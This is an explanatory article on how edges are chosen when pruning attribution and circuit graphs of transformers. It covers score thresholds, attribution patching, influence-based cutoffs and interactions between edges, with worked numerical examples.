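# Choosing which edges to keep in attribution and circuit graphs of neural networks

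## What are attribution and circuit graphs, and why are they cut down?

Attribution graphs and circuit graphs are maps of the computation inside a neural network. Each node stands for a part of the network or a pattern in its internal activity, and each edge (an arrow between two nodes) has a number for how strongly one node affects the other. The graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to use a trained network's weights and activations to work out which algorithms it runs. Most current work is on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Even a small transformer yields far more edges than anyone can read, so researchers delete most of them before interpreting the rest, which they call pruning. The simplest way to prune is to score every edge and delete those that score below a chosen threshold.

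### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream, which it updates at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from through a linear projection and adds its result back into. Attention layers consist of several parallel heads, each of which copies information into the current token's stream from the streams of other tokens, usually earlier ones. Two separable parts of a head control this copying. The query and key matrices (the QK circuit) set the attention pattern, which is how heavily the head draws on each token, and the output and value matrices (the OV circuit) determine what it copies. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) treat each token separately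 and pass their input through nonlinear units called neurons. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every token that could come next.

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to any component is a sum with one term for each earlier component. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one to get a "virtual weight" between the two, however many layers lie in between. Every component therefore has a potential edge to every later component, which is the initial source of excess edges.

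Single neurons don't work well as nodes because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept across many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are learned directions in the activations that are active on few inputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features by learning to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) instead uses transcoders, which are trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to that activation.

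The change of target simplifies the edges between features. An SAE feature before an MLP layer connects to an SAE feature after it through every neuron in the layer. Each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so the connection between the two features changes with every input. A transcoder replaces the whole layer, so the direct connection between two transcoder features at the same token is a fixed number, the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector.

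These nodes are partly the analyst's creation, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats feature graphs as hypotheses about the computation. Learned features may not be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

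### What an edge means

Researchers build three kinds of graph, and an edge means something different in each.

The nodes of a component circuit are attention heads and MLP layers, and each circuit is specific to one task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit of 26 heads that GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, uses to pick the right name to finish a sentence. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The evidence for such a circuit comes from ablation, which means replacing a component's value and seeing how the output changes. The replacement value can be zero, but later layers may depend on the component's average output, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve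 the grammar but erase the information about who is who. A third option is the component's value on a single other prompt.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) prefers that last option and automates the search. Its algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the value passed along the edge with the value from a corrupted prompt, and permanently deletes the edge if the model's predictions barely change. The score is thus the change in the final output after all later nodes have responded, so an edge deep in the network can score high only through the nodes that follow it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applies the same kind of measure to SAE features. It scores each feature by its indirect effect, the change in an output measure when the analyst sets the feature to zero, and estimates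 this effect from gradients to save computation. Gradient estimates are accurate only for small changes, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* advises using high scores as a shortlist for ablation.

An attribution graph covers one prompt, and its edges are direct effects. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it from what they call a local replacement model. They swap the MLP layers for transcoder features and add an error term wherever the features fail to match the original activations. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors (which rescale the stream before each layer reads it) at the values the original model produced on that prompt. With those nonlinearities out of the way, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and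 the candidate outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the virtual weight.

In a toy example with a three-dimensional residual stream, feature S responds to the word "Digital" and has the decoder vector (0.5, 0, 0.2). Feature T promotes outputs that begin with D and has the encoder vector (0.6, 0.3, −0.5). The virtual weight from S to T is the dot product of these vectors, 0.30 + 0 − 0.10 = 0.20. On a prompt where S has activation 4, the edge from S to T has weight 4 × 0.20 = 0.8. If all the edges into T add up to 2.0, S supplies 40% of T's input. On a prompt where S has activation 10, the edge grows to 2.0, and where S is inactive, there is no edge. If S is on an earlier token than T, an attention head has to carry its output to T's token, and the virtual weight also includes the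 head's OV matrix and its attention weight on that prompt.

S can also affect T through a feature M between them. If S raises M by 2.0, and M has a virtual weight of −0.4 onto T, then S lowers T by 0.8 through M. The direct effect of S on T is still +0.8, but the total effect is zero, so ablating S will not change T as long as M stays active. A list of edges ranked by direct effect can therefore disagree with one ranked by ablation even when both are correct. Wang and colleagues found the same ambiguity among attention heads and devised path patching, which changes only what travels along chosen paths and leaves out routes through other heads.

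When attention is frozen, an attribution graph doesn't show why the model attended to a particular token. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends on a second "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces that prediction to the earlier "Sally" token but leaves out that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this makes their graphs essentially useless. A later extension by the research group OpenMOSS adds attention nodes, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, now generates such graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

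The remaining kind of graph needs no prompt, because its edges come from the weights alone. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores every pair of an earlier writer and a later reader by how well their directions line up. With W for the writer's output matrix and R for the reader's input matrix, the score is C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖), which always lies between 0 and 1. For two neurons, it is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. A high score means that the weights permit a connection, but it doesn't show that the model uses that connection on any text. Normalisation also rescales the stream differently for each input, so the weights describe an interaction only up to a factor that varies with the input (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026).

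Weight graphs over features have a worse problem, interference. Millions of features share one stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, and two features that never activate together can have a large one. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features activate together, and *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reweights the circuits of image-recognition transformers in a similar way. The correction seems necessary, but it gives real inhibitory edges scores near zero, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is almost never active alongside it.

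*Circuit Insights* (2025) compared one feature's connections in the weights of Gemma 2 2B with its edges in the attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". A feature two layers further down had a very strong connection to it in the weights, and the same edge appeared in the attribution graph with a value of 8.03. The largest contribution on that prompt, 8.91, came from the token "all" itself, and other edges depended on the preceding words. This is only one feature, but the pattern fits what the definitions would suggest.

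### How large the graphs are

In the replacement models of Ameisen and colleagues, roughly a hundred features are active at each token. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore gives about 2,000 feature nodes and four million ordered pairs. Edges must run from earlier layers to later ones and cannot run backwards in the text, which leaves roughly a million possible edges. Doubling the length of the prompt quadruples this count. Ameisen and colleagues report millions of edges even for short prompts.

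Their default pruning keeps the nodes and edges that carry most of the influence on the output, which is about one node in ten and one edge in 500. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Some of the cutting happens earlier. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes edges for only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

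Component graphs are smaller. Conmy and colleagues count 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and ACDC kept 68 of them for a task about completing year ranges. Weight graphs are larger because no prompt limits which nodes are active. Wang scores 630 million candidate pairs in GPT-2 small and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B.

### What the cut is for

How much to delete depends on what the analyst wants from the graph, and there are at least three things to want.

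One reason to cut down a graph is to make a picture that a person can follow. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops edges with negligible attribution and has human experts derive the final circuit from what is left. Ameisen and colleagues leave even necessary parts out of their published diagrams when they are uninteresting, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. They deliberately do not measure whether these diagrams are enough to explain the output.

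Another is a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated, a property called faithfulness. This subgraph has to keep the uninteresting parts too. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some look for the components that help the model do the task, while others want every component that measurably affects its performance, including those that make it worse.

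The last is a list of the connections that really exist, each judged separately. The circuit for "Mary" and "John" shows how much this list can differ from the other two. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the name only when the regular heads are ablated. A readable picture of the normal computation can omit these backup heads, and a subgraph that contains the regular heads may reproduce the behaviour without them, but a list of real connections must include them. They also found heads that make the correct name less likely. Deleting those heads improves the model's score on the task but makes the graph a less accurate description of the model.

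A list of real connections needs a definition of "real". "Nonzero" will not do, as practically every pair of features passes that test. The analyst has to name a criterion, for instance that ablating the source changes the target by more than a stated amount, and the example of S, M and T shows that the choice between direct and total effect can reverse the verdict. Once there is a criterion, a known true-or-false label for each edge is the ground truth, and two ratios describe how good a cut is. Precision is the share of kept edges that are true. Recall is the share of true edges that are kept. Suppose a graph has 10,000 possible edges, of which 100 are true, and a threshold keeps 150:

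| | True edges | False edges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Dropped | 40 | 9,810 | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 60/150, or 40%, and recall is 60/100, or 60%. A stricter threshold might keep 50 edges, 40 of them true, which would double precision to 80% but lower recall to 40%. Accuracy isn't useful here because so few edges are true. The cut in the table labels 98.7% of edges correctly, but deleting every edge would label 99% correctly. Faithfulness can't replace precision and recall either, because the uncut graph reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly but has a precision of only 1%.

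Recall also takes more work to measure than precision. For precision, the analyst has to check only the 150 kept edges, or a random sample of them. Recall depends on the 40 true edges among the 9,850 dropped ones, and finding those by random sampling would take a great many checks. Conmy and colleagues used circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand as their ground truth. All 68 edges that ACDC kept for the year task were in the earlier circuit, so precision was perfect by that standard, though the earlier work may have missed some edges. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to implement a circuit they had specified in advance, which gave them a label for every edge in that purpose-built network.

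## How do score-based rules decide what stays?

An ordinary language model has no such labels, so analysts usually rank nodes or edges by score and keep those above a cutoff. The rules in this section select each item by its own score. They don't test whether the surviving edges work together, and none of them gives the probability that an edge is real.

### Four ways to cut a ranking

An absolute threshold keeps every edge that scores at least a set value. A top-k rule keeps the k highest-scoring edges. A percentage rule keeps a fixed percentage of the edges, starting with the highest-scoring, so the number kept grows with the graph. A cumulative rule keeps the highest-scoring edges until their scores add up to a chosen share of the total, such as 80%.

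These rules can keep very different numbers of edges from the same scores. The table shows how many edges each rule keeps in three example graphs. The concentrated graph has ten edges, with scores of 5, 3, 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The even graph also has ten edges, with one score of 1.2, two of 1.1, three of 1.0 and four of 0.9. The scores in each of these two graphs add up to 10. The padded graph is the concentrated graph plus 90 edges that score 0.01 each.

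| Rule | Concentrated | Even | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.95 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Top 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top 30% | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Smallest set with 80% of the total | 2 | 8 | 3 |

The absolute threshold is the easiest to interpret when the score is a measured effect, because every kept edge changes the output by at least the threshold. It also depends on the score's units, so multiplying all the scores by ten would put all ten of the even graph's edges above the threshold, while the other rules would keep the same edges.

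A top-k rule gives graphs of a known size, which makes methods easier to compare, but the share of the total it keeps depends on the graph. Three edges hold 90% of the total in the concentrated graph and only 34% in the even one. The percentage rule does badly on the padded graph, where it has to pick 20 edges from 90 tied ones that contribute almost nothing.

The cumulative rule adapts to how concentrated the scores are, but it can keep many tiny edges if their combined score is large. Adding a million edges with scores of 0.00001 to the concentrated graph doubles its total score, so reaching 80% of the total now takes all ten original edges and 600,000 of the tiny ones. Attribution graphs have a very large number of small nonzero edges, so this could matter in practice, and some methods apply an absolute threshold before the cumulative one.

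### Estimating the score of every edge at once

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm runs the model again for each edge it considers, which is slow even for GPT-2 small. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects together. Their method, edge attribution patching, treats the output measure L as a straight line in the value that an edge carries. The estimated effect of swapping the edge's value on the clean prompt for its value on a corrupted prompt is

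Δ = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

where ∂L/∂e is the gradient on the clean prompt. If an edge carries a single number that falls from 3 to 1, and the gradient is 0.2, the estimate is −2 × 0.2 = −0.4. Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted values, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every edge. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of prompts, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top k.

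They tested the method on three tasks and, like Conmy and colleagues, treated hand-made circuits as the truth. Over the whole range of k, edge attribution patching separated circuit edges from the others better than ACDC on two tasks, and a version of ACDC did better on the third. On the "Mary" and "John" task, keeping edges with an absolute score above 0.25 would have let in only six from outside the hand-made circuit. But 0.25 looks like a good threshold only when checked against that circuit, and an analyst studying a new behaviour doesn't have one to check against.

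Syed and colleagues found that gradient scores were poor estimates of edges' real effects on a task about completing Python documentation. The scores correlated only weakly (R² = 0.27) with the effects of actually replacing each edge's value, and the fitted line suggested that they were about twice as large. Such errors matter less for a top-k rule, which only needs the scores to put edges in a useful order. An absolute threshold such as "changes the logit difference by at least 0.1" loses its meaning if the score isn't close to the real change.

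Syed and colleagues recommend using edge attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. This combination beat edge attribution patching alone on the documentation task. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* uses the same filter but follows it with a learned form of pruning, and reports a 46% saving in time with no loss of faithfulness. Both methods lose any edge that the filter wrongly discards, because the second, better test only covers the edges that remain.

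The filter can fail when the gradient is zero. Suppose the output measure equals an activation z until z reaches 1, then stays at 1. If z is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, replacing the clean value with the corrupted value lowers the measure from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the gradient at z = 2 is zero, so edge attribution patching gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fix this with integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which inputs matter to a prediction. Instead of one gradient at the clean prompt, they average the gradients at m points on a straight line between the corrupted prompt's token embeddings z′ (the vectors that enter the first layer) and the clean prompt's embeddings z. The score of an edge from u to v is

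(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂z_v, with the sum over the inputs z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) for k = 1, …, m.

They use m = 5. In the example with the flat curve, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and the gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the score is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, much closer to the real effect of −1. This takes up to five times as much computation as the plain method, but still far less than testing every edge.

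The change also lets analysts score outputs with KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. KL divergence suits any task, but it is at its minimum of zero when the model runs unaltered, so its gradient on the clean prompt is zero for every edge. Averaging the gradient over blended inputs avoids this problem. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found circuits that were at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution patching.

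Both methods rank by absolute score, because ranking by signed score would discard the parts of the model that work against the right answer.

The edges in a plain top-n list don't necessarily connect. An edge can rank highly while every edge into its source falls below the cut. Hanna and colleagues therefore delete nodes and edges with no route in or no route out. They also prefer a greedy search to a top-n list because it gave more faithful circuits. They look for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, or roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small.

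### Separate cut-offs for features and edges

*Sparse Feature Circuits* uses two absolute thresholds. It scores every feature, keeps those that pass a node threshold, and then applies an edge threshold to the connections among them. Its gradient method resembles that of Hanna and colleagues but interpolates each node's output instead of the input embeddings. Hanna and colleagues found that interpolating node outputs performs about as well but is slower, because the computation required grows with the number of layers.

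Separate thresholds for nodes and edges are useful because the two can have different kinds of scores. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source library for building attribution graphs, describes feature circuits in which a feature's weight is a total effect and an edge's weight is a direct effect. A threshold of 0.1 for nodes would then be on a different scale from a threshold of 0.1 for edges.

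The order of the cuts also matters, because removing a feature removes all its edges, including strong ones. In the earlier example, the direct effect of S on T and its effect through M cancel. If S affects the output only through T, a node threshold deletes S, which removes the direct edge from S to T before the edge threshold is applied.

### The influence rule for attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues compute the direct effects between nodes exactly, then use the resulting graph to score each feature's importance. Under their rule, a feature is important if it supplies a large share of the input to other important nodes, and the output nodes are important by definition. They prune nodes first and then edges, each time keeping the highest-scoring ones until their scores add up to a set share of the total.

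We can show the steps on a small graph with one output L, three features A, B and C, and a token e. The raw edge weights into L are +3.0 from A, −1.5 from B and +0.5 from C. Feature B receives +0.5 from A and +1.5 from e, while A and C receive all their input from e.

The algorithm first divides the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. The edges into L have absolute values of 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 5.0, so L's input shares are 0.6 from A, 0.3 from B and 0.1 from C. B's input shares are 0.25 from A and 0.75 from e. These shares form a matrix, which is named A in the published pseudocode but W here to avoid confusion with feature A. Each row of W is a target, each column is a source, and each row with any inputs adds up to one.

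W contains only direct influence. Multiplying it by itself gives W², whose entry for a target and a source adds up all the two-step routes between them, and W³ does the same for three-step routes. The graph has no loops, so the powers become zero once they exceed the length of the longest route. Their sum is

W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. One matrix inversion therefore gives the influence of every node on every other along all routes.

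Next, the algorithm combines the influence on the different output nodes, weighting each output by the probability that the model gives it. With L as the only output and a weight of 1, the node influences are:

- A: 0.6 directly and 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 through B, or 0.675 in total
- B: 0.3
- C: 0.1
- e: 0.675 through A, 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 from its own edge into B, and 0.1 through C, or 1.0 in total

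A node's influence is the probability that a random walk backwards from L passes through it, where each step chooses a source with probability equal to its share. Every walk ends at e, so e has an influence of 1.0.

The node cut ranks the nodes by influence and keeps those that make up about 80% of the total. The edge step then recomputes the shares in the graph that is left, and gives each edge a score equal to its share of its target's input times the target's influence. The edge cut keeps the top-ranked edges that together hold about 98% of the total score. If the whole example graph goes through to the edge step, the result is:

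| Edge | Share of target's input | Target's influence | Edge score | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e→A | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 32.5% |
| A→L | 0.60 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 61.4% |
| B→L | 0.30 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 75.9% |
| e→B | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.225 | 86.7% |
| C→L | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 91.6% |
| e→C | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 96.4% |
| A→B | 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.075 | 100% |

The last edge a 95% cut keeps is the one from e to C, so it deletes the edge from A to B. A 98% cut keeps one more edge, the one from A to B. A reader of the 95% graph would conclude that A and B are separate routes to the output, but the 98% graph shows that A also feeds B.

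The edge scores add up to 2.075, although the output has a weight of 1. That total is the average length of the backward walk, because each route's weight is counted once for every edge on it. Long routes therefore count for more than short ones, and the thresholds are not exact percentages of the output. Ameisen and colleagues say that, "very roughly speaking", the thresholds can be read as the share of influence on the output that survives pruning.

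Anyone reimplementing the rule has to settle a few details that the pseudocode leaves open or gets wrong. With targets as rows, the order in which it multiplies the influence matrix and the output weights gives zero for every node, so the matrix needs transposing. Output nodes need an exemption from the node cut because they influence nothing else in the graph. The edge cut keeps the edge that takes the running share past the threshold, but the node cut drops the node that does so. In the example, e holds 48.2% of the node influence and e and A together hold 80.7%, so an 80% node cut, applied as written, would delete A, the most influential feature. Losing one borderline node is unlikely to make much difference in a graph with hundreds of surviving nodes.

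Ameisen and colleagues report a 500-fold reduction in edges, most of which probably comes from the node cut. That cut keeps about one node in ten, which leaves about a hundredth of the possible pairs, so the edge cut needs to remove only about four in five of the remaining edges to reach 500-fold. It can do this and still keep 98% of the total score because most of those edges have very small scores.

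Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds of 80% and 98% arbitrary. They say they set them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret.

### How the library applies the rule

The *circuit-tracer* library prunes with the algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues, and users can set both cut-offs. Hanna and colleagues' paper gives an example with cut-offs of 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists defaults of 0.8 and 0.98, though the version it documents seems to come from a copy of the original library. One of these settings keeps the edge from A to B in the example above and the other removes it, so a published graph needs its cut-offs stated beside it.

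The option's description on PyPI is also easy to misread. According to the description, the option keeps nodes with cumulative influence at or above the threshold. With nodes ranked from most to least influential, this would, read literally, keep the bottom of the list. The library probably keeps enough of the top nodes to reach the threshold.

Other rules cut the graph before the cumulative rule runs. The library includes the ten most likely next tokens as outputs, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. The command-line tool also limits the graph to 7,500 feature nodes by default, which is a top-k rule. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues use a similar procedure, repeatedly picking the most influential unexplored nodes and computing the edges into them until they reach a target number. They treat the remaining unexplored nodes as error nodes, which have no inputs. The cumulative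 rule's 80% is then a share of the influence in the computed part of the graph, and a feature whose importance depends on unexplored nodes may never appear in the ranking.

Building the raw graph takes more computation than pruning it, so it makes sense to keep the raw graph. The library can save it to a file and prune it later, when the user wants to look at it, so trying another cut-off doesn't require running the model again.

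### The same cut-offs on an image generator

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method, with the same 80% and 98% cut-offs, to FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. The model processes text tokens and image patches in two separate streams that exchange information through attention, and it turns noise into an image over a few steps. Each graph explains the input to one feature at one position and one step, so the calculation measures influence on that feature instead of on the output.

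The graph is cut several times before the cumulative rule is applied. An absolute threshold τ removes sources whose contribution is too small, along with features whose activation is too low. A budget of 1,000 backward passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end processor, then limits how many features get their incoming edges computed. For a target feature in the image stream, the resulting graph typically has about 10,000 nodes, because each feature appears once for every position where it is active.

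Mazur and colleagues next merge all the positions of a feature into one node and add up its edges. This leaves 900 to 1,000 nodes and 270,000 to 410,000 edges. The 80% and 98% cuts then reduce the nodes by a factor of about 2.4, to roughly 400, and the edges by a factor of about ten, to a few tens of thousands. In language models, the same percentages removed 499 of every 500 edges. The same settings can therefore shrink graphs by very different amounts, depending on how much earlier steps have removed and how concentrated the influence is.

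The merging adds signed values before pruning, so positive and negative contributions can cancel and their information is lost. If a feature contributes +5 at one position and −5 at another, the merged edge is zero and the feature seems irrelevant. Adding absolute values instead would give 10 and rank the feature near the top. Both sums are valid summaries, but the choice between them determines whether the edge stays.

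Mazur and colleagues also rank features within each stream instead of in one list, and they exempt error nodes from the cut. In their pruned graphs, the text stream supplies 89.9% of the total attribution at the first step of image generation and only 5.4% at the last. A single ranking could therefore drop nearly all the text features from a late graph, whereas separate rankings keep the main ones even when the whole stream contributes little.

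One of their experiments compares features from the graph with features from simpler scores. The model tends to draw some objects in their usual colour whatever the prompt says. For example, it draws a red stop sign when the user asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three companion features, and varied only how they chose the companions. For eight prompts with 30 images each, a blinded annotator judged whether the object had the requested colour and was still recognisable.

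| How the three companions were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Picked from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead over co-activation in producing the right colour was not statistically significant, but using the graph destroyed fewer objects. This is some evidence that the graph holds information that activations alone do not. It is weaker evidence for the pruning rule, because the researchers picked the three features from the graph themselves. The result also doesn't show whether 80% is a better cutoff than 60%.

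### What the influence score leaves out

Ranking edges by absolute value keeps inhibitory edges in the graph, and there is good reason to want them. In an image graph, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. Suppressing only the dog features turned a dog into a cat in 2.8% of images. Suppressing them less strongly and also inverting the text feature did so in 36.1%, though the difference in suppression strength means the comparison doesn't isolate the text feature's effect. Ranking edges by signed weight would have put this feature's edges to the cat features at the bottom.

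The drawback is that the influence rule adds up effects that cancel. In the earlier example with S, M and T, if T is the output, it receives +0.8 from S and −0.8 from M, so each has a share of 0.5. M gets all its input from S, so the influence of S is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.0, the highest possible value, although ablating S leaves T unchanged. A node threshold on total effect therefore deletes S, while the influence rule ranks it highest. Both results follow from the rules' definitions, but an analyst who reads "influential" as "removing this would change the answer" will be wrong about S.

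Cancellation can also lead the cut to delete an edge that determines the target's net input. If a target receives +5.0, −5.0 and +0.2, its net input is 0.2, but the last edge's share is only 0.2/10.2, or 2%. The cut would probably keep the two large edges and delete the small one. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the sources behave on other prompts, which a graph of one prompt doesn't show. If the two large inputs always cancel, the small one determines whether the target is active.

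Normalising can also overrate edges into targets that receive little input. Suppose X and Y have equal influence on the output. X has two inputs of 0.01, and Y has inputs of 1.0 and 9.0. Each edge into X has a share of 0.5, while the 1.0 edge into Y has a share of 0.1. Each edge into X therefore scores five times as high as the 1.0 edge, which is a hundred times larger.

Dividing by a target's total input keeps targets with large inputs from dominating the scores. A barely active feature usually has little influence to pass back, because its outgoing edges already include its activation. The division is most misleading when most of a feature's input comes from outside the graph. Mazur and colleagues, for instance, combine biases and other constant terms into a single number and leave it out. A feature that is active almost entirely because of that constant still passes all its influence back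 through its few small edges, even though they explain little of its activation.

Error nodes reduce the influence of features because they have no incoming edges, so the backward walk stops there. If the 0.75 that B takes from e came from an error node instead, the influence of e would fall from 1.0 to 0.775 and the error node would have 0.225. The original model may well have used e to compute what the transcoder missed, but the graph can't include that contribution in e's influence. When error nodes and features share one ranking, large errors also take up part of the 80%, leaving room for fewer features. Hanna and colleagues warn in their paper on the library that graphs may miss important mechanisms when much of the flow starts at error nodes.

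All these calculations use the numbers in the graph, without running the model to test what the pruned graph can do. Retained influence can therefore be 98% in a graph with large errors, and it can't include an influence that has no edge, such as a feature's effect on where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues write that the default pruning reduces "the behavior explained" by only 20%, which is a stronger claim than the calculation supports.

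Mazur and colleagues add a check that uses signed values. Before any cut, the contributions to a target add up exactly to its input minus the constant terms, so the check measures how much of that sum remains afterwards. In their pruned graphs for image features, feature nodes account for 46% of the sum, error nodes for 30% and the model's inputs for 12%, with the rest due to the thresholds and pruning. For text features, feature nodes account for 84%. The same 80% and 98% cuts therefore left graphs that differ greatly in how much of the target they explain through interpretable features. The cuts added only about four percentage points to the average error in the sum, so most of the gap for image features was there before pruning.

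This still measures the replacement graph, and testing whether a feature matters in the real model requires ablating it there. Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature's influence predicts the effect of ablating it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output does. That supports ranking features by influence, but it doesn't justify a cutoff of 80% over 60% or 95%.

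## How can edges be chosen together instead of one at a time?

The effect of removing an edge depends on which other edges remain, but a score-based cut uses the same number for an edge whichever others are kept. In the "Mary" and "John" circuit, for example, a backup head takes over when a regular name-copying head is ablated, which limits the damage. Ablating a backup while the regular heads are working does very little. An analyst who tests the heads one at a time can therefore underrate both kinds.

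### How edges hide each other

Suppose two edges each carry 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the output measure is the larger of the two values. Corrupting either edge alone leaves the measure at 1, because the other edge still carries 1, but corrupting both lowers it to 0. Since each edge has zero effect on its own, any threshold above zero deletes both, and the remaining circuit no longer produces the behaviour.

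*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* defines the interaction between two edges as their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects:

I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂.

For the redundant pair, I = −1 − 0 − 0 = −1. If the output measure is instead the smaller of the two values, the behaviour needs both edges. Corrupting either edge alone, or both together, then lowers the measure by 1, so I = −1 + 1 + 1 = +1.

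Some methods work in the other direction. They start from a fully corrupted run and restore edges to see how much of the behaviour comes back. Restoring one edge at a time reveals the redundant edges but misses the pair that has to work together:

| Output measure | Corrupt one | Corrupt both | Restore one | Restore both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two values | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
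| Smaller of the two values | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The interaction is the same in both directions, so it is a more stable description of the pair than either set of single effects.

Gradient scores can also hide interactions between edges. Suppose two edges feed the same component, each adding 1 to its input u on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output measure is L(u) = u − u²/4. The measure is 1 with both edges intact, 0.75 with one and 0 with neither. Corrupting one edge therefore has an effect of −0.25 and corrupting both has an effect of −1, so the interaction is −0.5. Plain attribution patching gives both edges a score of zero because the gradient at the clean input, u = 2, is zero. Averaging the gradient from u = 0 to u = 2 gives 0.5, so each edge gets a score of −0.5. These scores add up to the joint effect because each edge receives half of the interaction.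 But two independent edges that each contributed 0.5 to the measure would get the same scores, so the analyst still can't tell that these two partly replace each other.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* proves a general version for small, smooth changes. The interaction between two edges into the same component is approximately Δm₁ᵀQΔm₂, where Δm₁ and Δm₂ are the changes in what the edges carry and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. In the example, Q is −0.5 and both changes are −1, so the formula also gives −0.5. A method that uses only the first derivative at the clean prompt leaves out this interaction.

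Single-edge tests also look weak in real models. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) switched off circuit edges one at a time for four behaviours in eight language models. In the median circuit from an unmodified model, switching off any one edge lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. Some of those edges are probably unnecessary. But switching them all off amounts to running the corrupted prompt, so the rest must matter together, either because some edges compensate for the loss of others or because many small effects add up. Senthil Kumar also tested every pair of edges in 48 smaller circuits from retrained models and found at least one interacting pair in each circuit.

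Testing every pair of edges in a full graph is infeasible. The 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small form about 512 million pairs, and far more groups of three. Practical methods have to account for interactions without measuring them all.

### Testing each edge in what is left

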